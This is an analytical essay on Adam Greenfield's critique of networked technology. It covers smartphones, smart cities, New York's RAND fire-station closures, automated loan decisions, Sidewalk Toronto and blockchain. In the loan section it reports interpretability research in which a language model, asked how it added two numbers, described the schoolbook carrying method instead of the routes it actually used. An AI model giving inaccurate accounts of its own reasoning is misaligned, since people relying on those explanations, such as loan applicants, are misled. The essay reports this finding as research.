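# Adam Greenfield's political critique of technology in Radical Technologies

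## The book, its author and its argument

*Radical Technologies: The Design of Everyday Life* (2017) is a political critique of networked technology by Adam Greenfield, an American writer on cities who used to design software interfaces. It covers the smartphone, the internet of things (everyday objects, rooms and streets with sensors and a network connection), augmented reality, digital fabrication such as 3D printing, cryptocurrency, the blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check without a central authority), automation, machine learning and artificial intelligence. Greenfield explains how each one works and then asks who gains from it. His thesis is that companies sell these technologies as liberating, or at least neutral, but that in practice the technologies mostly strengthen the companies and states that already hold power.

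Greenfield had worked in the technology industry himself. He was head of information architecture, the work of deciding how a large website should be organised, at the Tokyo office of the web consultancy Razorfish. His *Everyware* (2006) was an early book about computing that spreads from the desktop into rooms and streets. From 2008 to 2010 he was Nokia's head of design direction for interfaces and services. He then founded a New York practice, Urbanscale, to design street furniture, signs and mobile applications to help people find their way around a city, but the attempt had failed by early 2012. He told Lynam (2018), in *Huh #40*, that clients always wanted to make money from each interaction, usually through data mining and targeted advertising, and that the respectful ways of doing so earned far less. In 2013 he published *Against the Smart City* and won a fellowship at LSE Cities,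 an urban research centre at the London School of Economics.

Greenfield's introduction, "Paris year zero", describes one evening in the city as networked sensors record it, so the reader first meets the people of Paris through the data their ordinary movements leave behind. The introduction also promises the reader practical knowledge. *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (2017), a review in Public Seminar, quotes Greenfield as saying that people who hope to keep any agency will have to learn where these technologies came from, how they work, and why they appear in the form they do.

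### The argument in five steps

1. Networked technology now stands between people and most of their daily acts.
2. Few people understand it, and fewer have any power over its design.
3. The design carries its makers' assumptions, so it is not neutral.
4. Presenting it as neutral, or as inevitable, removes those assumptions from debate.
5. In use it tends to "leave existing modes of domination mostly intact", a line that Ludlam, in a review of *Radical Technologies*, picks out from the book.

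Greenfield supports his opening claim largely by comparing what people carried before and after the smartphone became common. Around 2005, researchers from Keio University and Intel studied what people in London, Tokyo and Los Angeles carried each day: photographs, charms, keys, tickets, money and a phone that made calls. Returning to their inventory a decade later, Greenfield finds that the phone has replaced nearly everything on it, or soon will, except the snacks, breath mints and lip balm. Habits such as stepping into a florist's to ask directions disappeared too. He declines to call the new life better or worse, since people would hardly have let the phone replace so much if they saw no advantage in it. His concern is dependence. Catching a bus can now involve a handset maker, an app developer, a standards body and perhaps a hacker, and a traveller who loses the connection for a few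 metres may see a blue dot on a grey field instead of a map.

The traveller controls very little of this. Manufacturers call touchscreen gestures "intuitive", yet newcomers find them baffling and tend to blame themselves. Tracking is on by default, and many owners don't know how to turn it off, or that they can. If the designers of public space assume that everyone carries a phone, they may stop putting up the maps and signs that people without one rely on. The phone then becomes a necessity that nobody can use as intended without giving up data.

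Greenfield gave Mathew Lawrence a smaller example in *Emerging Technology*, an interview for the British think tank IPPR. The two had just bought coffee at a till with a camera facing the customer. Greenfield guessed that the café's supplier meant it for payment by facial recognition. The cashier did not know what the device was, was annoyed by the question, and could have done nothing about it. Even if Greenfield guessed wrong, the example holds, because the person working beside the camera all day could not have corrected him.

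Greenfield uses maps to make his argument about neutrality. A phone screen has no room to label every shop, so somebody has to decide which names appear. Increasingly, an algorithm decides based on the phone owner's past movements, searches, installed apps and even contacts. Two people on the same corner may therefore see different maps without being able to find out why. The choice of names also matters commercially. Greenfield cites Google's own figures, which show that four in five consumers use the map for local searches, half of those people visit a shop within a day, and one search in five ends in a sale.

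That establishes a commercial interest, and Greenfield also makes the larger claim that smartphones reproduce in their users an ideology that identifiable people developed in a particular place and time. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Radical Technologies Quotes*, he notes that the Stacks, his name for the few very large technology companies, all have their headquarters on the American west coast, three of them within ten miles of Stanford University, and that they share assumptions about who their user is and what that user wants. Their location makes a common outlook plausible, but it does not show which product features reflect that outlook. The map app would look much the same whatever its engineers believed, as long as the company depended on advertising.

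Greenfield stops short of determinism. He writes that design decisions "can never determine our actions outright", but that they condition how people approach the world. As an example, he invites the reader to imagine modern dating without the leftward swipe. The book's political argument depends on this qualification, because there is little point in arguing about design unless it influences behaviour without fixing it.

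Claims that a technology is inevitable shut down argument about it. Public Seminar takes Greenfield to mean that consumers often know about the conditions in which workers make their devices, and accept them because companies have sold the technology as inevitable. The book's fullest case is the smart city, where officials and vendors claim that the software that helps to run public services is neutral. Greenfield can sound like the people he opposes, since he calls the phone's screen unavoidable and told Lawrence that he saw no meaningful way to opt out. His two positions are consistent only if individual choice is separated from public choice, because a legislature could still change what phones record by default even if a person may have no practical way to refuse one.

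The plainest evidence of domination is in how phones are made. Workers around Shenzhen assemble most handsets over long hours for low wages, with high rates of injury and suicide. Miners in the Congo, often children, dig the cobalt for the batteries by hand. Much of the tin in the solder probably comes from the Indonesian island of Bangka, where, according to Greenfield, mine runoff has destroyed 70 percent of the coral reefs and the work kills about one miner a week. Public Seminar describes this strand, about how new technology helps maintain economic inequality, as the most successful in the book because the evidence is concrete.

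The line Ludlam quotes is weaker than the book's thesis, though. A technology that leaves domination "mostly intact" has failed to disrupt it but hasn't necessarily strengthened it. To support the stronger claim, Greenfield needs to show capture, the process by which those who already hold power turn a new tool to their own ends, whatever its makers intended. The smartphone chapter alone isn't enough to show this.

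### Judging a system by what it does

Towards the end of the book, Greenfield borrows a test from Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and organisations). Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and saw no sense in crediting a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Fox (2017), in a review of *Radical Technologies*, explains that applying the test means setting aside what a technology's makers intended, however noble, and looking at what it does in practice and how quickly it ends up entrenching existing power.

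Greenfield reasons the same way in his remarks to Lynam about LinkNYC, a network of street kiosks in New York. The operators say that the kiosks give the public information. Greenfield looks at the advertising on their sides and the business relationships behind them, and concludes that they exist to show adverts.

Greenfield's distrust of the word "potential" is related to this test. In another passage that readers have posted on Goodreads, he discusses people who hope to run shared, participatory institutions on a blockchain. He says he comes from an intellectual tradition in which there is no such thing as potential. There are only states that a system has been in and states that it has not, and the only way to learn whether it can reach a new state is to do the work of getting it there. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who says that a cooperative could run on a blockchain,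 and they can meet it only by building one.

Judging a tool by its present effects cannot separate its nature from its circumstances. If the city, rather than an advertising consortium, paid for the same kiosk on the same pavement, the kiosk might do roughly what Urbanscale set out to do. The book's account of 3D printing is a counterexample to Beer's test. Greenfield blames one company's patents, those of Stratasys, for some twenty years in which the technology made almost no progress. Anyone who had applied the test during those years would have blamed the machine for the effects of the patents.

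A defender of the test can answer that Beer was talking about systems, and that the kiosk, its contract and its owners form one system and should be judged together. This defence keeps the test valid but narrows its scope. Judging the whole system teaches us little about the same hardware under another owner, which is an arrangement many of Greenfield's readers on the left would like to try.

With Urbanscale, Greenfield had tried to bring about a state of affairs that did not yet exist. He concluded from the attempt that, at least in technology, nobody can at present design systems that treat people with respect and also make a profit. One small firm's experience over about two years is weak evidence for such a sweeping conclusion, and he conceded to Lynam that his own failings as a manager might explain some of the failure, "maybe even most of it".

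Greenfield also treats harms and benefits differently, refusing to accept unrealised benefits as evidence while warning of harms that have not happened. Fox describes the book's concern that an official record which looks harmless today may serve a persecutor tomorrow, as Dutch identity-card data served the German occupiers. The Dutch case did happen, but extending it to data from a modern phone means reasoning about a state the present system has not been in, which is also reasoning about potential. Caution may well justify the difference, but that would take an argument about risk, which the doctrine about potential does not contain.

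Beer's test also cannot establish that an effect is bad. People can object to child labour in a cobalt mine without a theory, but it is harder to explain why losing something distinctively human is bad, and the Public Seminar reviewer finds Greenfield weakest on this point. In the chapter on artificial intelligence, Greenfield dismisses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, as mechanical and nothing like intelligence. The reviewer objects that he never explains why a machine's difference from people is worrying in itself. Greenfield told Lawrence that the criticism was fair.

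### Greenfield among other critics

Greenfield mostly names influences from outside the criticism of technology. He told Lynam they include a group he calls the mid-century empirical humanists: Jane Jacobs on cities, the sociologist Erving Goffman, the architectural writers Bernard Rudofsky and Christopher Alexander, and perhaps Hannah Arendt. He admires their good sense and respect for ordinary intelligence. He also mentioned the anarchist Murray Bookchin, whose neglected books later inspired Kurdish women's uprisings. Radical Technologies acknowledges Beer and uses the phrase "Californian Ideology" with a numbered note. Public Seminar groups Greenfield with Nick Srnicek and Benjamin Bratton.

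The phrase "Californian ideology" comes from a 1995 essay of that name by Barbrook and Cameron, two media theorists at the University of Westminster. The essay describes a fusion of San Francisco's bohemian culture with Silicon Valley's high-tech industry, in which faith in technology lets everyone expect to be "both hip and rich". It is held by a "virtual class" of skilled, well-paid contract workers who have kept the hippies' personal freedoms and accepted the market. The left-wing version looks forward to an electronic agora where all can speak, the right-wing version to an electronic marketplace free of the state, and the ideology accepts both uncritically. Against the free-market version, Barbrook and Cameron point out that American defence money subsidised successive generations of computers, federal money funded the internet for its first twenty years, and hobbyists invented the personal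 computer.

Greenfield agrees with Barbrook and Cameron about why the ideology spread. He told Lawrence that it met few barriers because it suited the needs of capital, and admitted that he had championed the techno-libertarian hopes of 1993 himself. They disagree about the remedy. Barbrook and Cameron want a mixed economy with an active state, and their model is Minitel, the online network that France's nationalised telephone company launched in 1981 by giving away terminals. Greenfield is a municipalist, who would give power and shared property to towns and neighbourhoods. He expects local ownership of some infrastructure to do good, but he is not very confident that it would be enough.

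Critics still use the label "Californian Ideology". Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, extended the analysis twenty-five years on, and Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the *New York Times* that the ideology "was real and correct". This helps Greenfield's case, because a prominent believer has accepted the critics' name for the belief. But Schneider also recalls that during Donald Trump's first term, when *Radical Technologies* came out, technology workers staged walkouts, formed unions and forced employers to give up surveillance and military contracts. Greenfield portrays the companies as having a single outlook, which seems to describe their owners better than their staff.

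Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is the standard source for the idea that a design can settle a political question. His example is a set of bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly had built too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers could not reach the beach. Greenfield shares the view that physical arrangements can favour some people over others. Winner goes further and argues that some objects by their nature require a certain politics, as an atomic bomb requires a rigid chain of command. A test based on observed effects does not need to assume that objects have such natures. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that regulations already kept buses off those parkways, so the bridges are a warning for both men against attributing to a design an exclusion caused by a rule.

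Evgeny Morozov is closest to Greenfield in his account of how problems are framed. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), excerpted in Policy Options, Morozov attacks "solutionism", the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. He thinks the mistake is made before anyone proposes an answer, when someone decides that inefficiency or ambiguity is a fault. Greenfield objects to the smart city on similar grounds, and both claim Jane Jacobs as a forerunner. But Morozov told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, in Schüll's *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, that his book was mostly about the discourse of pundits and bloggers, and that he included gadgets partly to keep readers interested. Greenfield examines the gadgets themselves, down to the antennae and the magnetometer. Schüll pressed Morozov on why he treated technology as a consequence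 of ideology when his own examples showed it shaping behaviour. Greenfield's view that design conditions behaviour without determining it allows for ideology shaping technology as well as technology shaping behaviour.

Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism* (2017) treats data as a raw material that companies extract by placing themselves between groups of users. Greenfield says much the same of the phone's map, where moneymaking is built into navigation. Srnicek, however, explains platforms through economic history, especially the long slowdown in manufacturing since the 1970s and the cheap money that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Greenfield's account of the phone includes little of this history and focuses more on what the business model does to users than on why investors wanted it.

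Greenfield and Bratton both emphasize the scale of computing. *The Stack* (2016) describes planetary computing as a structure of six layers, from the minerals in the earth up through cloud, city, address and interface to the user. Greenfield likewise treats the handset as part of a system that includes satellites, undersea cables and mines, though he uses the term "Stacks" for companies rather than for the whole structure. Bratton calls the structure an accident, the unplanned result of many separate projects. Greenfield, however, insists to Lawrence that particular people and institutions produced the ideology in the phone, and on that view somebody is answerable for it.

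Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* came out in 2019, too late to influence Greenfield. Zuboff's central idea is behavioural surplus, the data that a company collects beyond what it needs to provide or improve a service and then uses to predict what people will do. Greenfield had already made nearly the same distinction about phone location records. A network needs a handset's rough location to connect it, while the high-resolution tracking on top of that serves the map vendor's business. But Zuboff firmly separates the technology from the economic logic that directs it, and she regards that logic as a rogue form of capitalism that the law could ban. When Lynam asked Greenfield what stood between theory and practice in design, he answered "capitalism", without specifying a particular form of it.

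## The smart city and the automated loan decision

A smart city runs its services using sensor data and software. Around 2010, companies such as IBM, Cisco and Siemens sold governments the idea, and in his 2013 pamphlet Greenfield took the claims in their sales literature literally. Shareable's *A Review of Adam Greenfield's Against the Smart City* notes that he spends most of the pamphlet on three developments planned for supposedly empty land: New Songdo in South Korea, Masdar City in the United Arab Emirates and PlanIT Valley in Portugal.

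Siemens made the boldest claim, forecasting in 2008 that cities would have autonomous computer systems with "perfect knowledge of users' habits and energy consumption" that would regulate resources optimally. In *Against the Smart City*, Greenfield argues that this forecast rests on the belief that each individual or collective need has "one and only one universal and transcendently correct solution", that software with the right inputs can find it, and that a government can write it into policy without distortion. He used the sentence again in *Radical Technologies* (2017), and Fox's review of that book quotes it.

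His first objection is that people's choices shape the data before any software runs, although two senior IBM executives argued to him that "the data is the data". Moving a pollution sensor up or down a few metres changes the reading, and a police commander who needs good figures can record a serious assault as a minor one. When planners can't measure something, such as "innovation", they use a stand-in, such as the number of patent applications.

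Even with perfect data, residents would still want incompatible things. More police on a street reassure some people, make others uneasy and put a few in danger. Gentrification gives small shopkeepers an opening and drives out the neighbours who gave the place its character. Greenfield told Lawrence that city politics means roughly accommodating as many of these demands as possible without doing too much injury to anyone else. If no allocation satisfies everyone, somebody has to decide whose wishes give way, because sensor data can't settle that question even if software carries out the decision.

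Greenfield misuses the term "Pareto-optimal" in this argument, though his conclusion still holds once the term is corrected. He writes that a city can have no "Pareto-optimal" solution, by which he means that not everybody can get everything they want. To economists, an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one person better off without making another worse off. Any finite list of options contains at least one such outcome, and usually contains many, so the planner's difficulty is having too many. The planner cannot use the Pareto test to choose between one that favours tenants and one that favours shopkeepers. Greenfield cites Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), but Sen proved that no rule for collective choice can always respect unanimous preferences while leaving even two people the final say over one private matter each.

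A vendor could reply that nobody believes the brochures. Some employees admitted this to Greenfield, saying they only meant to adjust street lighting or traffic flow to demand, and he suggested they talk to their copywriters. His response addresses the brochures but not this more modest version of the smart city. That gap matters because, as McQuire points out in *The city without qualities*, most real smart cities are piecemeal additions to existing places and look little like Songdo.

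But modest systems also involve political choices. Harvard Magazine's *Cities Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (2019) describes a simulation of Boston's South End that, if built, would have removed the bike lanes, crosswalks and walkable shopping streets that make people want to live there. The researcher Ben Green concludes that anyone who makes a system more efficient has first decided what counts as inefficient.

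### Which fire stations to close

Greenfield's main historical evidence is New York's attempt to use a mathematical model to decide where to station its fire companies, each a crew with its engine or ladder truck. In 1969 the city and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had grown through work for the Air Force, founded the New York City-RAND Institute. Fire alarms had more than tripled since 1956, to 240,000 a year, and the city needed to cut costs.

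The analysts judged fire cover by response time, which they measured from the closing of the firehouse door to arrival at the street alarm box. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, object that the team had decided early on not to use deaths, injuries or fire damage as measures. The Wallaces are epidemiologists who have campaigned against the closures since the 1970s. Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes the analysts' 1975 justification, in which they presumed that quicker responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

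One model estimated the average response time T in a district as

T = k × √(A / (C − U))

where A is the district's area, C the number of companies stationed there, U the number unavailable because they are already out, and k a constant that depends on driving speed. The square root has a large practical effect. If a district has sixteen free companies, losing one lengthens the estimated response by about 3 percent. If it has four, losing one lengthens it by about 15 percent. Cuts therefore look cheapest where companies stand closest together, and New York had put them close together where it had the most large fires.

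RAND then sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes and evened out response times within each class by removing a fire company from any district that responded faster than its class average.

The models left out a lot, including the two to ten minutes a crew may need between reaching the alarm box and getting water on the fire. This takes longest in crowded tenements. Because the analysts lacked data, they at first assumed that every truck drove at 20 miles an hour. They later timed 2,000 runs by fifteen units, but eleven of those units worked in Lower Manhattan and none was a fire engine.

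Greenfield's further claim that the analysts refused to treat traffic as a factor is unfair. They tested for it in a field experiment and found that traffic and time of day made little difference to speed. However, the runs were in Lower Manhattan, so they are poor evidence about the Bronx. Ed Ignall, one of the analysts, saw a bigger gap in the research. In a memo of 1972 or 1973, he proposed comparing the damage in past fires with the distance the crews had travelled. He also asked what a minute of response time was worth, but the closures went ahead without an answer.

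Politics also shaped the comparison. According to *The Fires Next Time*, a *New Politics* review of Joe Flood's history *The Fires* (2010), the busiest fire companies were in the ghettos, and the least used were in comfortable parts of Queens and Staten Island and in city councilmen's neighbourhoods. A straightforward model would have led the city to cut the least used companies, but the fire chief, John O'Hagan, had RAND redesign the models to compare ghetto companies only with one another.

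The city cut 35 fire companies between 1972 and 1975. The South Bronx and Brownsville, in Brooklyn, were among the districts that lost cover, and both were poor, overcrowded and already had more fires than most. Firefighters' unions complained that the city was targeting Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods, but two courts disagreed. McQuire quotes Judge John Cannella, who found in 1972 that the choice of companies rested solely on "neutral, nonracial, scientific, and empirical data". This ruling is the episode's strongest support for Greenfield's thesis, because the court took the existence of a calculation as proof that nobody had made a political choice.

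An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. A city has to close one of two fire stations.

| | Close station A | Close station B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls delayed per year | 1,000 | 400 |
| Delay per call | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Total delay | 1,000 minutes | 800 minutes |
| Longest delay | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

With the same data, which one the city closes depends on the rule it uses. It closes B if it wants the smallest total delay, and A if it wants to keep the longest delay as short as possible. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because switching from either to the other hurts somebody.

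Now suppose that crews currently reach A's callers in three minutes and B's in five. Closing A would raise its callers' wait to four minutes and leave B's at five, while closing B would leave A's at three and raise B's to seven. A city that evens out response times, as RAND did, therefore closes A. The busier district loses its station because it had been well served. Thomson found the same pattern decades later. Of 26 companies that New York closed in 2003 or proposed to close in 2011, 21 were in or right beside the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

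Historians disagree about whether the closures caused the burning of the Bronx. Penguin Random House's summary of Flood's book *The Fires* attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people to cuts in fire cover based entirely on RAND's models. Greenfield, who relies on Flood, likewise writes that the poorest neighbourhoods burned "as a direct result". The Wallaces argue that fire spreads through a district like a contagious disease, so late or inadequate responses lead to more fires and abandonment.

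RAND's side never accepted this. The summary of RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes the recent changes as only "based partially on this analysis". *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, the published reply to the Wallaces, treats their critique as a repeat of allegations they had been making for more than three years. McQuire, who is also critical of the models, doubts that fire was the main cause of the city's destruction in those years.

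The most serious rival explanation comes from the historian Bench Ansfield, whose *Born in Flames* (2025) blames landlords and their insurers. After the riots of the 1960s, Washington set up a scheme to keep insurers in the inner cities, and under it landlords could insure a building for far more than it was worth. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the book, tells of one who paid $5,000 for a building, insured it for some fifty times as much and hired a handyman to burn it with seventeen families inside. (He botched the job.)

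Public housing, where nobody could collect a payout, hardly burned, though that may partly be because towers and old tenements don't burn alike. The thousands of private buildings that the city took over from landlords who owed tax also hardly burned, which is much stronger evidence that insurance payouts encouraged arson. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* cites an estimate that the insurance scheme caused 13,000 extra fires in New York state in a single year. Arson fell after 1977, when, according to Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns*, the city prosecuted more arsonists, the state let local governments take unpaid taxes out of insurance payouts, and the insurers began to vet properties properly.

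The share of the fires that were arson is still disputed. Flood thinks landlords set only a minority, and the Wallaces point out that proven arson was always a small share, though arson is hard to prove. The two explanations are partly compatible, because insurance bears on why fires started and the missing fire companies bear on how far they spread. The closures probably made a disaster worse, but Greenfield's phrase "direct result" overstates their role. His argument about neutrality doesn't depend on that claim, because the choice to compare ghetto companies only with each other was political regardless of the fires that followed.

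### The loan officer and the model

In the fire case, the public could eventually obtain the formula. Greenfield thinks machine learning has made that impossible. He asked Lawrence to imagine an old-fashioned loan officer, who could say that an applicant had good references, or that he looked shifty and his paperwork didn't check out. A bank could, in principle, hold that officer to account and reverse the decision. With a neural network, Greenfield said, the justification for an outcome is "irretrievable", even for the bank. The refusal might have depended on whether the applicant filled in the form in block capitals, but the applicant would never find out and could not appeal. He concluded that calls for algorithmic accountability, however well meant, are "misguided".

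The comparison is too favourable to the loan officer. Greenfield concedes that banks seldom held officers to account, and an officer's stated reason may not be the real one, since calling an applicant "shifty" can easily hide a judgment based on race. Human lenders and officials had marked whole districts of New York as bad risks and deprived them of loans for repairs years before anyone modelled the fire stations.

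The block-capitals example also doesn't support Greenfield's point. A bank that suspects handwriting affects its model's decisions can submit the same application twice, once in capitals and once not, and compare the outcomes. It doesn't have to understand the network's internal workings to do this. Researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

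The law also already addressed more of this problem than Greenfield acknowledged. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The European Union's data protection regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and a right to contest those decisions.

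The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The court said the counterfactual approach might work, in which the company tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

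Dun & Bradstreet had pleaded trade secrecy, which is a problem for Greenfield's account. The company argued that its method was valuable property, not that nobody could explain it. Many credit scores come from fairly simple statistical models. By treating the secrecy as a technical fact about neural networks, Greenfield accepted the kind of inevitability claim he attacks elsewhere and excused the companies.

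He was closer to the truth about the most complex models. Research on large language models, which are much harder to interpret than a typical credit score, has recovered some of the reasons for their outputs but far from all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's models added two numbers. The model used two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers got a satisfying account from their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So "irretrievable" is too strong, but a lender would be unwise to trust a model's own explanation for refusing a loan.

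Counterfactuals have limits as well. If either another 3,000 euros of income or a different postcode would have secured the loan, the lender can choose which one to mention to the applicant. Knowing what would have changed the decision also doesn't settle whether the lender should have considered it. Public Seminar reports Greenfield's related worry that algorithms cannot make allowances for a person's circumstances. An explanation would not solve this problem, but a right to have a human reconsider the case might help, provided the human has the time and authority to disagree with the score.

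Regulators can also hold lenders accountable by comparing refusal rates across groups of similar applicants, which doesn't require knowing why a model refused any one of them. Calls for accountability therefore look less misguided than Greenfield thought, though the Austrian customer had to go through a regulator and several courts over a ten-euro phone contract.

### Records in the hands of a state

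A state can do far more harm with personal records than a lender who refuses credit, and the book's starkest example is the Netherlands under German occupation. Fox's review of *Radical Technologies* describes the occupiers turning identity-card data into a weapon, but the history is slightly different. Before the war, Dutch municipalities already kept thorough population registers, which listed each resident's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. The occupation authorities made the identity card compulsory only in 1941, using a design by a Dutch official, Jacob Lentz, that was very hard to forge. That year they also ordered Jews to register, and officials could check the returns against the older records.

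The Germans and their helpers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, against roughly 40 percent in Belgium and a quarter in France. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who have studied the misuse of population data, count the Dutch registers among the reasons for the difference. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, give more weight to how freely the German police could organise deportations from the Netherlands. Either way, the registers support Greenfield's warning better than the cards do, because they were harmless when clerks compiled them. The registers were kept on paper, and the danger came from the decision to record religion at all. A city that wants to heed the warning should therefore worry first about what data it collects.

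The book's other example now looks inaccurate. In Fox's summary, China is using machine learning to give citizens "karma points" that will determine their access to nearly everything society provides. Many Western journalists wrote the same thing at the time. Later scholarship, including Rogier Creemers's 2018 study of China's social credit system and Vincent Brussee's book *Social Credit* (2023), found no single national score for citizens and very little machine learning.

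The Chinese government's social credit system consists mostly of records on whether companies and people obey regulations and pay what they owe. Its most severe measure is a court blacklist that bars people who fail to comply with judgments from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities tried giving residents points, which officials often entered by hand. The score that many foreign reports referred to is Sesame Credit, a commercial product from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It mainly earns users perks such as rentals without a deposit.

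The corrected account still describes a system that can harm people. In 2017 the journalist Liu Hu found that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case. The court acted under a published rule, and no algorithm judged his character. The Chinese system therefore supports Greenfield's concern about states that hold files on their citizens, but is weak evidence for his concern about machine learning.

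### Sidewalk Toronto

If the smart city were inevitable, it should have arrived in Toronto. In October 2017, a few months after *Radical Technologies* came out, the public agency Waterfront Toronto chose Sidewalk Labs to plan Quayside, a twelve-acre site on the lake. The prime minister came to the announcement. Sidewalk Labs belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was headed by Daniel Doctoroff, a former deputy mayor of New York. It also had a stake in the consortium behind New York's LinkNYC kiosks. By 2016, according to Places Journal's *Instrumental City*, the company reportedly wanted to build a futuristic city from scratch.

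Sidewalk Labs proposed timber towers, heated pavements, robot deliveries and sensors throughout. Opposition grew quickly. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser in 2018 when the company would not guarantee that other firms on the site would strip identifying details from their data as they collected it. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued in 2019, and residents formed a campaign called Block Sidewalk. The company's full plan, published that June, was about 1,500 pages long and extended beyond Quayside to a district of about 190 acres. In October, Waterfront Toronto limited the project to the original twelve acres. Sidewalk Labs pulled out in May 2020, weeks before the agency was due to vote on the project.

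Doctoroff blamed the pandemic, saying that economic uncertainty had made it impossible to build the twelve acres at a profit without giving up the core of the plan. Campaigners credited the public pressure that had already scaled the project back. A third explanation, which combines the two, is that the company had always needed the larger site to earn back its costs, so the October agreement left it with a weak business that the pandemic then ended. The timing fits this third explanation best, but nobody can know whether Alphabet would have stayed if the property market had been normal.

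Either explanation counts against the claim of inevitability, since a project that a recession or a land agreement can stop was never inevitable. The difference matters more for Greenfield's politics, because citizens can turn down a smart city by organising if the campaigners are right, whereas Toronto avoided one by luck if Doctoroff is. In 2022 Waterfront Toronto gave the site to two conventional property developers, whose plan offered affordable flats and a car-free park.

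## Blockchain, 3D printing and the large platforms

Companies designed the smart city to sell to governments, so it predictably serves both. Greenfield argues that tools whose inventors hoped to spread power also end up serving companies and governments, because those who already hold power capture them. In a passage posted on Goodreads about software that promises to remove human bias from decisions, he writes that "in every instance" existing concentrations of power have captured it.

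Capture can happen without anyone planning it. At a Virtual Futures event in London in July 2017, named *Radical Technologies* after the book, Greenfield gave the example of a webcam that sells for ten pounds. The manufacturer makes two or three pennies on each one, and any spending on security would wipe that out. Competition on price therefore leaves cameras unprotected, and strangers can use a search engine to find ones pointing at babies' cots, though nobody wanted this result.

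### How a blockchain moves trust

When a bank records a payment, its customers rely on the bank's copy of the accounts. A blockchain is instead a record copied across many computers. To spend bitcoin, the owner signs a message with a secret key, and the computers check the signature and check that the owner hasn't already spent the money. Some of them, called miners, gather valid payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error. The winner adds the block to the chain and receives new bitcoin. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old payment must redo the puzzle for that block and every later one, faster than everyone else extends the chain.

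Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, worked out the odds in 2008. Suppose a cheat has a share q of the network's computing power, and everybody else has the remaining share p. If q is smaller than p, the cheat's chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is

(q / p)^z

A cheat with a tenth of the computing power who is six blocks behind has about one chance in 530,000 of catching up. With more than half the power, the cheat is certain to succeed eventually. Bitcoin users therefore still have to trust that no one party controls half the computing power. In June 2014 a group of miners, GHash.io, briefly passed that level, and the danger receded only because members left.

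This supports Greenfield's claim to Lawrence that the blockchain is not "trustless" but only moves trust to other institutions and processes, which are global, poorly understood and beyond democratic review. He goes too far in adding that the procedure may be more opaque than any process of state, since anyone can inspect bitcoin's code and payments, which is more than a bank allows. His point about accountability is stronger, because a bank's customer can go to court or complain to a regulator, while somebody who sends bitcoin to the wrong address has no one to appeal to.

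The media theorist Leistert quotes Greenfield as writing that questions about how people collaborate "are being legislated at the level of technological infrastructure". Greenfield traces the rules to the Extropians, a group of Californian libertarians in the 1980s who thought free individuals should deal with each other only by contract. Most of their ideas, such as freezing their heads until science could revive them, came to little. But he told the London audience that a few of them set about building the financial system such individuals would need, "and it worked".

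Greenfield believes that blockchain's makers aimed to starve the state of taxes. If he is right, blockchain is an awkward example of capture, because its makers got roughly what they wanted. It disappointed the later enthusiasts on the left, who hoped that the same technology would run shared institutions.

### The DAO

Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, applied the idea to programs as well as payments. Its computers all run the same instructions and compare results, so a program known as a smart contract can hold money and pay it out without a bank or a court. In April 2016 programmers at a German start-up, Slock.it, used one to create an investment fund called The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which ventures to back.

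According to *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility*, newspapers raved when The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, quickly raised $160 million, although it claimed to have no managers, executives or board. In fact, a panel of curators, most of them prominent in Ethereum, had to approve an address before the fund could pay it. The fund's terms also said that the code overrode any plain-language description of it. DuPont (2017) describes the hope behind the fund as a new social order whose rules of governance ran on a ledger nobody could alter.

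On 27 May, three researchers called for a moratorium. On 12 June, Slock.it's Stephan Tual assured investors in a post, also cited in Gerard's *The DAO*, that a newly discovered flaw, the "recursive call" bug, put none of their money at risk. Five days later, somebody used the bug to drain about a third of the fund.

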